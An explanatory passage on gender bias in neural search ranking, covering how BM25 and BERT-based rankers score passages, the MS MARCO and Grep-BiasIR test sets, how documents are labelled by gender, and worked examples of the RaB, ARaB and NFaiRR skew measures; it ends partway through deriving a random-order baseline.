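# Gender bias in neural information retrieval

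## What does it mean for a search model to rank by gender?

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with search, which means finding the documents in a large collection that answer a query and putting the best ones first. Neural information retrieval does this with neural networks, most of them built on a language model first trained on a large amount of ordinary text. That text associates some jobs and activities with men and others with women, and a search engine built on the model may reproduce those associations in its results. Someone who asks how to negotiate a salary, without mentioning gender, could get a page of advice about men. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, reported that neural rankings favor men more than keyword search does, but later studies using other measures have disagreed.

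### Three ways to score a passage

Large search systems almost always work in two stages (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*). A fast retriever searches the whole collection, which may hold billions of documents, and keeps a few hundred or a thousand candidates. This retriever is usually the keyword formula BM25 or a neural model called a bi-encoder. A slower re-ranker, a cross-encoder, then scores those candidates again and sets the final order.

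Take the real Bing query "how important is a governor?" and the passage "The governor is the chief executive of the state. He implements the law." The passage is shortened from a search result in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021).

BM25 dates from the 1990s and looks only at the words that query and passage share, here "governor" and "is". Each shared word $t$ adds to the score:

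$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q \cap d} \log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The logarithm is larger for rarer words, where $N$ is the number of passages in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. The fraction increases each time the word is repeated, but by less each time. Here $f_t$ is how often the word occurs in this passage, $|d|$ is the passage's length, avgdl is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants that the engineer sets. If 20,000 of 8.8 million passages contain "governor", this passage is of average length, and $k_1$ is 1.2, then the logarithm is about 6.1 and the fraction is 1, so "governor" contributes 6.1. A second mention would raise that to about 8.4. A word found in half of all passages contributes nothing, and "is" will contribute close to nothing. The word "He" adds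 nothing to the score because the query does not contain it.

A cross-encoder reads the query and the passage together, as one sequence made up of a marker token, the query, a separator, and the passage. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and at every layer each vector takes in information from all the others. "Important" can therefore interact with "chief executive", a link that BM25 would never make, and "governor" can interact with "He". After the last layer, the model keeps only the marker's vector, and a single linear layer turns it into a score by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) introduced this use of the language model BERT. It used the probability that a passage is relevant as the score, and sorted BM25's top 1,000 passages by it. The method is slow because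 the whole network has to run once for every pair of query and passage. According to *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021), this adds seconds to each search.

A bi-encoder avoids that computation by turning the query and the passage into separate vectors, typically of 768 numbers each. The score is their dot product (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers) or a similar measure. The search company can compute the passage vectors in advance, so only the query has to go through the network at search time. Training moves a query's vector towards those of relevant passages and away from those of irrelevant ones.

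An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how gender could affect this arithmetic. The first number stands for "about state politics" and the second for "male rather than female". If the encoder has learned to associate governors with men, the query's vector might be (2, 0.3), even though the query has no gendered word in it. The passage with "He" might be (2, 0.5), and the same passage with "She" (2, −0.5). The dot products are 4.15 and 3.85, so the male version ranks slightly higher. The numbers in real vectors aren't labeled like this, and whether real encoders behave this way has to be tested by experiment.

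### What the encoder brings from its training text

Both neural designs start from a pretrained encoder, a language model trained on a large body of text before being adapted to search. The best known, BERT, was trained on a corpus of books (800 million words) and the English Wikipedia (2,500 million words). *BERT* (2018) describes training the model to predict words hidden at random and to learn the relation between pairs of sentences.

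Training a model to predict hidden words is a good way to teach it what words mean, but it also teaches the model how they are used. In "the governor said that ___ would sign the bill", the model's best guess is the pronoun that usually follows "governor" in the books and encyclopedia articles it was trained on. This training greatly improves search. Xu and colleagues give the example of a query for "computer" that should find a document about a "PC", though keyword matching can't connect the two words. But the kind of training that teaches a model to associate "computer" with "PC" can also teach it to associate "governor" with "he".

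It is well established that encoders learn gender associations. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) traces the evidence back to a 2016 study of word2vec, an earlier method that gives each word one fixed vector. The vectors completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The study used the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction among the vectors, then measured how far along it other words lay. The second number in the invented example is a simplified version of this measurement. Later work found similar associations in BERT. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) tested models that businesses use to turn text into vectors, and found that "nurse" and "homemaker" tended to be closer to female terms, and "CEO" and "manager" to male ones. However, the models differed on some occupations, and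 the size and even the direction of an association could change with the words used to test it. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a particular search model leans a certain way just because pretrained encoders in general have gender associations.

BERT is also no longer the usual starting point for the strongest retrievers. *Matryoshka Re-Ranker* (2025) notes that the top performers on MTEB, a standard benchmark for text vectors, all build on large language models, and *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) describes recent retrievers as repurposed generative models. Most research on gender in rankings, including work from 2026, still uses BERT and its smaller relatives.

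### MS MARCO and the measures of search quality

Most of that research also uses one collection, MS MARCO, which Microsoft released for training and testing question-answering systems. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) built it from about a million questions in Bing's logs and 8,841,823 passages from some 3.6 million web documents. For each question, Bing's software supplied around ten passages, and human editors marked the ones they used to write an answer. Nobody asked the editors to mark every good passage, and Nogueira and Cho count about one relevant passage per query on average. An unmarked passage that answers the question equally well therefore counts as a miss. If the marked passage says "he" and the unmarked one says "she", a model gets credit only for finding the "he" passage.

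Researchers usually evaluate only the results above a cut-off, often the top 10. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) scores each query as 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or 0 if there is none above the cut-off, and averages the scores over all queries. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives credit for every relevant passage above the cut-off, with less credit for lower positions, and divides the total by the total for the best possible ordering.

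BERT greatly improved results on the first of these measures. On MS MARCO, with a cut-off of 10, Nogueira and Cho report an MRR of 0.167 for BM25 and 0.365 for their larger cross-encoder. Training on less than 0.3% of the available examples was enough to beat the best earlier system, which suggests that much of the gain came from pretraining. Neither measure accounts for gender, so a ranking in which every result describes a man can get a perfect score on both.

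### Skewed lists and sensitive scores

"Gender bias" in this literature means two things. One is skew in results, where a query that doesn't mention gender returns more about one gender than the other. The other is sensitivity in scoring, where the model scores a text differently when only its gender words change.

The governor query shows the first kind of bias. In the example that Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl print, a BERT cross-encoder's top three results lean male because the second uses "he" for the governor throughout, while the first and third describe the office without mentioning a man or a woman. To test for the second kind, one would change "he" to "she" in the second result, leave everything else alone and score it again. If $s(q,d_m)$ is the score of the male wording and $s(q,d_f)$ is the score of the female wording, the model is more sensitive to gender on this text the further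 $s(q,d_m)-s(q,d_f)$ is from zero.

A gender-skewed result list and gender-dependent scoring can each occur without the other. If every passage about governors in a collection says "he", BM25's top ten results for a query about governors will all be male. But changing "he" to "she" in one of those passages would not change its score, because the query contains neither pronoun. The list is entirely male even though the scoring does not depend on gender. Rekabsaz and colleagues make the same point with nurses: if every document that mentions a nurse refers to a woman, any ranker will return a list of documents about women.

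In the invented example, the bi-encoder gave the "He" passage 4.15 and the "She" passage 3.85. Suppose the collection holds ten passages about the office of governor that use no gendered words, and that all of them score above 4.15. The top ten results then contain no gendered words, but the model still has its preference, which would show with a deeper cut-off or a different collection. A model's preference can also offset an imbalance in the collection. If most passages use "he", a model that favours "she" may return a more even list than one with no preference.

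A similar separation appears in real systems. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) swapped gendered words and names throughout MS MARCO for their opposites, then compared how BM25 and three cross-encoders ranked the two versions. BM25 had the least balanced lists of the four, and its rankings changed the least under the swap, although the models were close on this measure. BM25's rankings presumably changed a little because some of the swapped words, especially names, also occur in queries. The study does not establish whether the cross-encoders' greater sensitivity is related to their more balanced lists. It also notes that such a swap may miss part of what a model has learned. If "nurse" carries a female association, changing the pronouns around it leaves that association in place.

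Gender sensitivity is harder to interpret when gendered wording is compared with neutral wording, because the neutral version may share more words with the query. The test set *Grep-BiasIR* (2022) pairs 118 gender-neutral queries with documents in three versions. For the query "career opportunities nurse", the versions explain why nursing is a great career for women, for men and for "you". *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) examined some of the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions and found that the neutral word often appeared in the query too, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". Replacing "partner" with "husband" in the passage removes a matching word. BM25 would also score that passage lower, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect a stereotype.

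### When a skewed list is appropriate

Some searches should favor documents about one gender. Chen and colleagues say that searches about pregnancy or ovarian cancer should rank documents about women first. Queries that name a gender or a person can also call for a gendered ranking. A search for a king of ancient Rome, for example, should return pages about men, so Rekabsaz and Schedl exclude such queries from their test. For other queries, gender has no bearing on how useful a document is. Chen and colleagues give "how to become CEO" and "salary negotiation tips" as examples. Male, female and neutral versions of the same advice should rank alike for these queries, and a systematic preference for any version counts as bias.

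Rekabsaz and colleagues set a stricter standard for whole lists of results. For queries where a gender skew would be socially harmful, they expect a fair system to represent the genders evenly or not at all. They include the governor query in this group because a skew would reinforce existing stereotypes about careers.

One objection to balancing results by gender is that if most of the governors people have written about were men, a faithful sample of the web will contain "he" more often, and an even list corrects the record instead of reflecting it. The case for correcting it rests on how results affect readers. Rekabsaz and colleagues cite earlier research that users tend to take search results as a picture of how the world is, in which case a list that reproduces an old imbalance also helps to sustain it. Experiments can test that claim about users, but the case also depends partly on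 a judgement about what search engines are for, which experiments cannot settle. That judgement is harder for less clear-cut queries. Rekabsaz and colleagues include "how do i figure my normal bmi" among the queries that call for balance, on the grounds that a female lean would suggest that weight matters more for women, though a reasonable person could classify it differently. Chen and colleagues test ways of adjusting a model's response to gender but deliberately do not define the desirable response.

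### Gender as two categories

Nearly all of this work treats gender as male or female. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge in a footnote that this "neglects the broad meaning of gender" but call it a practical necessity, given technical constraints and the limited scope of their study. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl also cite a "practical constraint", and Abolghasemi and colleagues follow the earlier papers. The constraint arises because these studies detect gender by counting words. "He" and "she" are frequent and mostly unambiguous, but "they" may refer to one non-binary person or to a group, and counting words cannot distinguish the two.

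In *Much Ado About Gender*, Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023) reviewed papers on search and recommendation from five leading venues between 2017 and 2021. Of the 73 that used gender as a variable, 62 treated it as binary without acknowledging that it is not, and none had a category that affirmed non-binary identities. Pinney and colleagues regard fairness audits as one of the better uses of gender data, but they warn that an audit confined to two genders may reinforce discrimination against everyone else. They advise against methods that cannot handle more than two groups, even when the current data are binary, because better data may become available. A measure that subtracts female words from male words is one such method. Adding a third label for "neutral" documents does not solve the problem because, as Pinney and colleagues point out, the absence of gender is not the same as a non-binary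 gender.

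## Which queries make a fair test, and how is a document's gender decided?

A test for skewed results needs queries that don't call for documents about one gender, and a rule for deciding which gender, if any, each document is about. Researchers' choices of queries and rules limit what their studies can show.

### Queries with unusually skewed results

Several studies use a set of 1,765 non-gendered queries that Rekabsaz and Schedl took from MS MARCO. The set is not a random sample, because they drew it from queries whose results leaned most toward one gender. They ran MS MARCO queries through seven rankers, BM25 and six neural models, and measured how far the words for one gender outweighed the words for the other in each query's top 10 results. For each ranker, they listed the 500 queries with the most male results and the 500 with the most female. The 14 lists overlapped, so together they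 held 3,924 different queries instead of 7,000.

Some of these queries, such as "who was oprah winfrey", had skewed results for an obvious reason. To find them, Rekabsaz and Schedl asked three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to put each query into one of four categories. They used the majority's choice and dropped the 174 queries that had no majority. Of the other 3,750, the workers classed 1,202 as male, 742 as female and 41 as referring to other or multiple genders ("how long was shakespeare married to ann"). That left 1,765 non-gendered queries, a little under half.

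Because of the pooling, researchers can use this set to study how rankers behave where results are most skewed, but not to measure how skewed an ordinary search is. The pool contains about 7% of the 55,578 MS MARCO queries that Rekabsaz and colleagues give as the source. The seven rankers also determined which queries were included, which matters when researchers use the set to compare those same rankers.

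A non-gendered query can still have a gendered topic. One of the 1,765 non-gendered queries is "what is the meaning of resurrect". Many passages about resurrection are presumably about Jesus, so a male lean in the results may come from the topic rather than from a stereotype about men.

The workers' labels have since helped to find more queries of this kind. In *Refairmulate*, Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT classifier on 3,709 of the labelled queries, reaching an accuracy of up to 86%. They ran it over MS MARCO's much larger set of training queries, kept the ones it classed as neutral and paired each with an automatic rewording, which gave 321,604 pairs. These are closer to everyday searches, because nobody picked the original queries for their skew. They include "Mig 29 fighter vs f16" and a question about how long marigolds take to grow. But given the classifier's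 accuracy, some gendered queries will have got through. The 41 queries about other or multiple genders also seem to have been left out of the training data, since removing them from the 3,750 leaves 3,709 and the classifier has no category for them.

### Queries where a skew could do harm

Skewed results about marigolds probably do little social harm, so Rekabsaz and colleagues searched the 1,765 queries for those where a skew would matter. Two postdoctoral researchers with expertise in bias independently checked that each query was non-gendered and judged whether gender bias in its results would be "socially problematic". Bias counted as socially problematic if the query belonged to an area where gender equality is still hard to achieve: education, career, health, violence and exploitation, social inequality, or politics. The final set of fairness-sensitive queries contains the 215, about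 one in eight, that both researchers accepted on both counts.

One of the queries is "when do babies start eating whole foods". Rekabsaz and colleagues assigned it to the area of social inequality and career, reasoning that results about mothers would support the norm that women look after children, which might affect women's careers. They published the area and reasoning along with the queries, so other researchers can dispute individual choices. They describe the set as a starting point.

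The same two researchers also chose 30 queries from the 2019 Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Three crowd workers had again removed the gendered queries first, but this time nobody had selected queries for skewed results. Rekabsaz and colleagues found that results for the 30 TREC queries were already close to perfectly balanced, while the 215 MS MARCO queries left clear room for improvement. They call the MS MARCO set the more challenging benchmark and use the TREC set mainly to see what a standard collection looks like. Thirty queries is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the skew on the 215 queries may not be typical even of sensitive topics.

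### Documents in three versions

MS MARCO passages differ in many ways besides gender, so a ranker may put a passage about a man first because it answers the question better. *Grep-BiasIR* removes that problem by keeping the content fixed. One member of the team wrote the 118 queries, which cover seven topics, including child care, appearance and career. For each query, the team used Google to find one document that answers it, and found or wrote another that does not. They then made male, female and neutral versions of each document by swapping words such as "father", "mother" and "parent", which gives 118 × 2 × 3 = 708 documents.

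Chen and colleagues print the three versions of the relevant document for "career opportunities nurse":

| Version | Title | What the text calls nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Female | Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for Women | a great choice "for females" |
| Male | Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for Men | a great choice "for males" |
| Neutral | Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for You | a great choice |

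All three go on to give the same reasons, among them high demand for nurses, a good salary and flexible hours.

Two postdoctoral researchers reviewed the dataset and kept only the queries and documents they rated as high quality. They also removed less obvious signs of gender. For example, a neutral list of scientists has "Baker" instead of "Sara Josephine Baker". They then recorded which gender they expected the stereotype for each query to lean toward, such as female for "how to easily clean at home", and left it unspecified unless they agreed.

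This design is good for testing whether gendered words change a document's score. It can't show how skewed a real list of results would be, because every query comes with equal numbers of male, female and neutral documents. The comparison with the neutral version is also harder to interpret. Someone who searches for "career opportunities nurse" hasn't mentioned their gender, so an article addressed to women may be less useful to them than one addressed to everyone, and ranking the neutral article first is arguably correct. The comparison between the male and female versions doesn't have this problem.

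*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the dataset is small and entirely in English. Its makers say that the person who wrote the queries and the two reviewers are all women from a Western background, and that some of the stereotypes they expected may be old-fashioned. Before their own analysis, Chen and colleagues corrected typos in the dataset and removed cases where a gendered term was part of a proper name. They also had to make the versions the same length, because swapping a single word can change the number of tokens, as with "maternity", which is one token in the models they studied, and "paternity", which is several.

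### Paired job titles in other languages

Most job titles in Spanish or German show gender, so researchers can build pairs without writing whole documents. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) translated a set of English job titles into German, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Translation software tends to pick a gender by stereotype, so they translated each title within the sentences "He is: …" and "She is: …" and then removed the extra words. When both translations were the same, as with the Portuguese "analista de dados" (data analyst), they marked the title as neutral. The German set has 99 masculine and feminine pairs of queries and 5 neutral queries, and the French set has 60 pairs and 44 neutral queries. They corrected only the Spanish translations by hand.

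This test puts the gender in the query and checks whether "profesor" and "profesora" (a male and a female teacher) bring up the same list of jobs. A system can score well even if its underlying encoder has gender associations. In the 2025 round of TalentCLEF, a competition for systems that match people with jobs, one team translated every job title into English first. According to *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (2025), this removed the grammatical gender, so there was no gender difference left to affect the results. Translating the titles may be sensible for an employer, but the resulting score doesn't reveal much about the encoder.

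The 2026 round used whole candidate profiles that were identical except for names and gendered job titles. Gasco et al. (2026), in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026*, treat a stable ranking as evidence that a system can handle these particular changes, but not that it is fair in general.

### Counting gendered words

Ordinary web passages don't come in versions labelled by gender, so someone has to decide which gender each is about. Ratz, Schedl and colleagues (2024) single out this step in *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison* as a reason reliable measures of bias are hard to define.

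Researchers usually decide a document's gender by counting gendered words. Rekabsaz and Schedl used 32 words for women, such as "she", "woman" and "her", and 32 for men. They took the words from earlier studies of bias in word vectors and acknowledge that the lists only approximate the presence of gender in a text. Rekabsaz and colleagues lengthened the lists to 158 words each by adding first names, because a passage can be about Susan without often calling her "she". They chose names that US birth records showed were given to one gender at least 75% of the time. The longer lists cover more passages about individual people, but they will work less well for names that are rare in the United States.

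Rekabsaz and colleagues turn the counts into a neutrality score for each document, from 0 (only one gender appears) to 1 (neither appears, or both appear equally often). To reduce noise, they treat any document with at most one gendered word as fully neutral, which can matter a lot for short passages. For example, the shortened passage from the previous section reads "The governor is the chief executive of the state. He implements the law." Its only gendered word is "He", so it scores 1. If the second sentence were "He implements the law in his state", the passage would contain two male words and no female ones, and it would score 0.

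Counting also ignores who the words refer to. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nine-year-old patient who comes to a clinic with "his mother", who has trouble managing her son's hair. The female words balance the male ones, so the passage scores 1. A language model labelled it male because the patient is a boy. Mousavian and colleagues consider that correct, although the passage is arguably about both the boy and his mother.

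Word counts also miss some simpler cases. Mousavian and colleagues give their annotators a sentence, labelled "male", that describes Elon Musk as a billionaire entrepreneur and inventor. The sentence contains no pronoun or gendered noun such as "man", so a word list that lacks "Elon" would find nothing in it.

### Labels from people

To check word counts against human judgement, Mousavian and colleagues built MSMGenderBias, a labelled collection of passages. They drew 20 queries at random from the set of 1,765 and 20 from the set of 215, and took the top 10 passages that BM25 and three cross-encoders returned for each. Removing duplicates left 893 passages. Three crowd workers labelled each one as male, female or neutral, and an expert decided when all three disagreed. The final labels are 636 neutral, 144 male and 113 female.

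The researchers accepted only experienced workers from the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, and threw out the answers of anyone who got more than 20% of the hidden test questions wrong. Even so, the workers' agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.575, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the final labels are therefore debatable, and a method that assigns a different label isn't always wrong.

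The instructions also limit the labels to explicit references to a man or a woman. Workers were told to treat words such as "nurse", "soldier" and "jewelry" as neutral, so a passage could rely heavily on stereotypes about nurses and still be labelled neutral, while the plain description of Elon Musk is labelled male. The labels record which gender a passage mentions, although the paper calls them "gender bias". They are suitable for measuring skew in a list of results, but they can't test the paper's suggestion that language models pick up subtler kinds of bias, because workers were told to ignore associations that a passage doesn't spell out.

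### Labels from language models

Mousavian and colleagues then asked five language models to label the passages in MSMGenderBias and the documents in *Grep-BiasIR*. They tried prompts with no examples, one or three, and for GPT-4o they also tried a prompt that asked for reasoning. For comparison, they used the neutrality score of Rekabsaz and colleagues and counted every document that scored below 1 as gendered.

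Accuracy is a poor guide here, because 636 of the 893 passages are neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right 71% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of documents on which the two sets agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each label appears in each set. Always answering "neutral" gives a kappa of 0.

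The table shows the word lists and the best prompt for each of the three strongest models, along with the "always neutral" program for comparison.

| Method | Classes | Accuracy, Grep-BiasIR | Accuracy, MSMGenderBias | Kappa, Grep-BiasIR | Kappa, MSMGenderBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 3 | 33% | 71% | 0 | 0 |
| Word lists | 2 | 57% | 78% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 3 | 91% | 80% | 0.86 | 0.46 |
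| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one example | 3 | 81% | 82% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one example (MSMGenderBias) or none (Grep-BiasIR) | 3 | 84% | 78% | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The word lists had an easier task than the models. They only had to separate neutral documents from gendered ones, while the models also had to identify the gender. A model that labelled a male passage female was marked wrong, but the same answer would have been right on the easier task. With two classes, the models would have scored at least as well as they did, so their lead in accuracy may be larger than the table shows.

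Language models beat word lists by a wide margin on *Grep-BiasIR*, where the word lists did worse than a program that always answered "gendered", which would be right about 67% of the time. On real web passages the advantage is smaller and depends on the prompt. Mousavian and colleagues tried 16 combinations of model and prompt on MSMGenderBias. Only 3 were more accurate than the word lists, and 4 had a higher kappa. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a kappa of 0.57 with one example in the prompt, but only 0.22 with none and 0.28 with three. The researchers found the best prompt by testing on the same passages, so its score is probably somewhat too high. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

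The paper doesn't state how the word lists' errors on MSMGenderBias are distributed, but this can be calculated from their exact accuracy (0.7839), their kappa (0.3868) and the numbers of neutral and gendered passages. The word lists correctly labelled 600 of the 636 neutral passages but recognised only 100 of the 257 gendered ones, so they missed about 61% of the passages that people saw as being about a man or a woman. The threshold is one likely reason, since it labels any passage with only a single "he" or "she" as neutral. A word count can therefore rate a list of results as more neutral than a reader would.

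A language model makes fewer of these mistakes but may make others that are harder to notice. Mousavian and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly labelled 92% of the documents in *Grep-BiasIR* that involve stereotypes about women and 87% of those that involve stereotypes about men. For Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a weaker model, the figures were 63% and 76%. If a model overlooks one gender more often than the other, its labels can make a balanced list look skewed, or hide a real skew. Anyone who uses such labels to compare rankers should check the error rate for each group, because overall accuracy doesn't show the difference.

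### Documents about non-binary people

None of these methods can recognise a document about a non-binary person. *Grep-BiasIR* counts "them" and "their" among the words that make a document neutral. Work in other languages has a similar gap. About 68% of the studies covered by *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) represent only men and women, and 17% include non-binary identities.

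Longer word lists could help in some languages. Spanish has newer forms such as "abogade" alongside "abogado" and "abogada", the masculine and feminine words for a lawyer. But García-Sardiña and colleagues explain that translation software wouldn't have produced the newer forms, and that even the prompt "They are: …" would give a plural with a stereotyped gender. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) provides gender-labelled sentences in English and 29 other European languages, and people checked a sample of the labels. However, the sentences are for testing stereotypes in language models and don't come with search queries.

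Language models could label such documents by using context to tell whether "they" means one person or several, but so far they aren't reliable at it. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes lower accuracy and more misgendering with singular "they" and with newer pronouns such as "xe" than with "he" and "she". *ProText* (2026), a set of longer texts about people who use "he", "she" or "they", leaves out the newer pronouns because models already had so much trouble with "they". *ProText* also mentions, but doesn't measure, that models sometimes confuse the main person's gender with that of someone else in the text. If that happens often, passages like the one about the boy and his mother could be difficult for language models as well as for word counts.

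## How is the gender skew of a result list calculated?

Researchers have proposed several formulas that combine the labels or word counts of single documents into one number for the whole result list. The choice of formula can change which of two lists counts as more skewed, and sometimes which gender a list leans toward.

Suppose a ranker returns three passages of 50 words each:

| Rank | Male words | Female words |
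|---|---|---|
| 1 | "he" twice | none |
| 2 | none | none |
| 3 | "he" once | "she" three times |

The list has three male words and three female words, so it is balanced by a plain count. But the first result, which readers are most likely to see, mentions only a man.

### Subtracting female words from male words

Rekabsaz and Schedl start with the "gender magnitude" of each document, which comes in two versions. The Boolean version is 1 if the document contains at least one word from the list for that gender, and 0 otherwise. The term-frequency version also takes account of repetition:

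$$\text{mag}^m(d)=\sum_{w\in V_m}\log \text{tf}(w,d)$$

Here $V_m$ is the list of male words and $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in document $d$. The female magnitude $\text{mag}^f(d)$ is calculated the same way from the female list, $V_f$. The logarithm keeps a passage that repeats "he" twenty times from dominating the result.

Rank bias, or RaB, is the average difference between the two magnitudes over the top $t$ results for a query $q$:

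$$\text{RaB}_t(q)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left[\text{mag}^m(d_i)-\text{mag}^f(d_i)\right]$$

where $d_i$ is the document at rank $i$. A positive value means that the list leans male, and a negative value that it leans female.

In the Boolean version, the first result of the example contributes 1 − 0 = 1. The second contributes 0, and so does the third, because it contains words of both genders. RaB is the average, 1/3, or +0.333. In the term-frequency version, with natural logarithms, the first result contributes log 2 = 0.693, the second contributes 0, and the third contributes log 1 − log 3 = −1.099, for an average of −0.135. The same list leans male under the Boolean version but female under the term-frequency version.

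Part of this disagreement is reasonable, since the Boolean version doesn't account for "she" occurring more often than "he" in the third passage. The rest comes from an oddity in the formula. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a word that occurs once has no weight, and the single "he" in the third passage is not counted. A passage containing "he", "man" and "father" once each would have a male magnitude of 0. Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) print the same formula in *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*.

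A programmer can avoid the problem by adding 1 to each count before taking the logarithm. In the example, the first result then contributes log 3 = 1.099 and the third log 2 − log 4 = −0.693, so RaB becomes +0.135 instead of −0.135. Anyone reproducing a term-frequency result therefore has to check the code that produced it, because the code may not implement the printed formula.

RaB treats every rank above the cut-off alike. Average rank bias, or ARaB, gives more weight to the top by calculating RaB at every cut-off from 1 to $t$ and averaging the results:

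$$\text{ARaB}_t(q)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{x=1}^{t}\text{RaB}_x(q)$$

The Boolean RaB of the example is 1 at the first cut-off, 0.5 at the second and 0.333 at the third, so ARaB is +0.611. The term-frequency values are 0.693, 0.347 and −0.135, which average +0.302. In the term-frequency version, RaB at the third cut-off is negative, indicating a female lean, but ARaB is positive, indicating a male lean, because the male result comes first.

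The first result is included in all of the averages and the last in only one, so with a cut-off of 10, the first result counts about 29 times as much as the tenth. In the newer measures below, the first result counts about 3.5 times as much as the tenth.

### Opposite skews that cancel

A signed score shows the direction of a skew, but researchers usually average scores over many queries, so skews in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a search engine returns only pages about women for a query on nursing and only pages about men for a query on governors. The Boolean scores are −1 and +1, which average 0, the same as for an engine whose lists were all balanced, even though each user saw pages about only one gender.

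*Gender Bias in BERT* (2023) describes the same drawback in tests of sentiment classifiers, programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. It therefore reports two averages, one of the signed values and one of the absolute values.

An average of absolute values has the opposite weakness, because chance alone keeps it above zero. Suppose four of the ten results for each query contain gendered words, and a coin toss decides whether each of the four is male or female. Over many queries, the signed Boolean RaB averages close to 0, which is correct for a process with no preference, but the absolute value averages 0.15. Readers therefore need both averages, since a small absolute skew may be noise and a signed average near zero may hide large skews that cancel out.

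Abolghasemi and colleagues add that ARaB has no upper or lower limit, which makes scores hard to compare between queries. This is true of the term-frequency version, where a long passage with many gendered words can reach a high score, but the Boolean version always lies between −1 and 1.

### Rewarding neutral documents

Rekabsaz and colleagues avoided cancellation between queries by dropping the sign. Their measure, NFaiRR, averages the neutrality scores of the documents in a list. If $n_m$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of male and female words in a document, and the ideal is an equal share of each, their definition of neutrality simplifies to:

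$$\omega(d)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n_m+n_f\le\tau\\[4pt] 1-\dfrac{|n_m-n_f|}{n_m+n_f} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Rekabsaz and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 1, so a single gendered word doesn't count. A document with six female words and four male ones scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The three documents in the example score 0, 1 and 0.5.

The next step weights each score by its position and adds them up:

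$$\text{FaiRR}(q)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\omega(d_i)\,p(i),\qquad p(i)=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

These weights, $p(i)$, are the ones nDCG uses to measure search quality. For the first three ranks they are 1, 0.631 and 0.5, so the example gets 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.631 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.881.

That number needs a standard of comparison. A query whose candidate documents are nearly all about one gender can't produce a high total, whatever the order. Rekabsaz and colleagues divide by the best total that any ordering could reach, much as nDCG does. They take a background set of candidate documents, sort it from most to least neutral, and calculate FaiRR for the top of that ideal ranking:

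$$\text{NFaiRR}(q)=\frac{\text{FaiRR}(q)}{\text{IFaiRR}(q)}$$

If the background set contains only the three documents in the example, the ideal order has neutralities of 1, 0.5 and 0. IFaiRR is then 1 + 0.315 + 0 = 1.315, and NFaiRR is 0.881/1.315 = 0.670.

The result depends on the background set. Rekabsaz and colleagues used the top 200 passages from BM25, while Abolghasemi and colleagues used the whole collection. A collection of millions of passages always has enough neutral ones to fill the top of the ideal list, so IFaiRR becomes the sum of the position weights, which is 2.131 for three results. The example then scores 0.413 instead of 0.670 for the same list. The two background sets give the same score for any query with at least ten fully neutral passages in BM25's top 200. The scores still differ for queries where neutral passages are rare, and a study of bias is likely to concentrate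 on those queries. Mousavian and colleagues normalise by the best score among each query's candidate documents, so their NFaiRR values are not directly comparable with those of Abolghasemi and colleagues.

Because NFaiRR drops the sign, it also can't show which gender a list leans toward. Swapping "he" and "she" throughout the example leaves the score at 0.670. A researcher who wants to know whether neural rankings return more male-leaning results needs a signed measure as well.

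### What a shuffled list would score

A low NFaiRR may be due to the ranker or to the documents it had to choose from. To separate the two, Rekabsaz and colleagues calculate what a random ordering of the same documents would score on average. They call this baseline "ranker-agnostic".

Averaging over every possible order sounds impractical, since 200 documents have more orderings than a computer could ever list. But in a random order, every rank has the same expected neutrality, which is simply the average for the set. For a set $S$ with average neutrality $\bar{\omega}$, the expected total is therefore:

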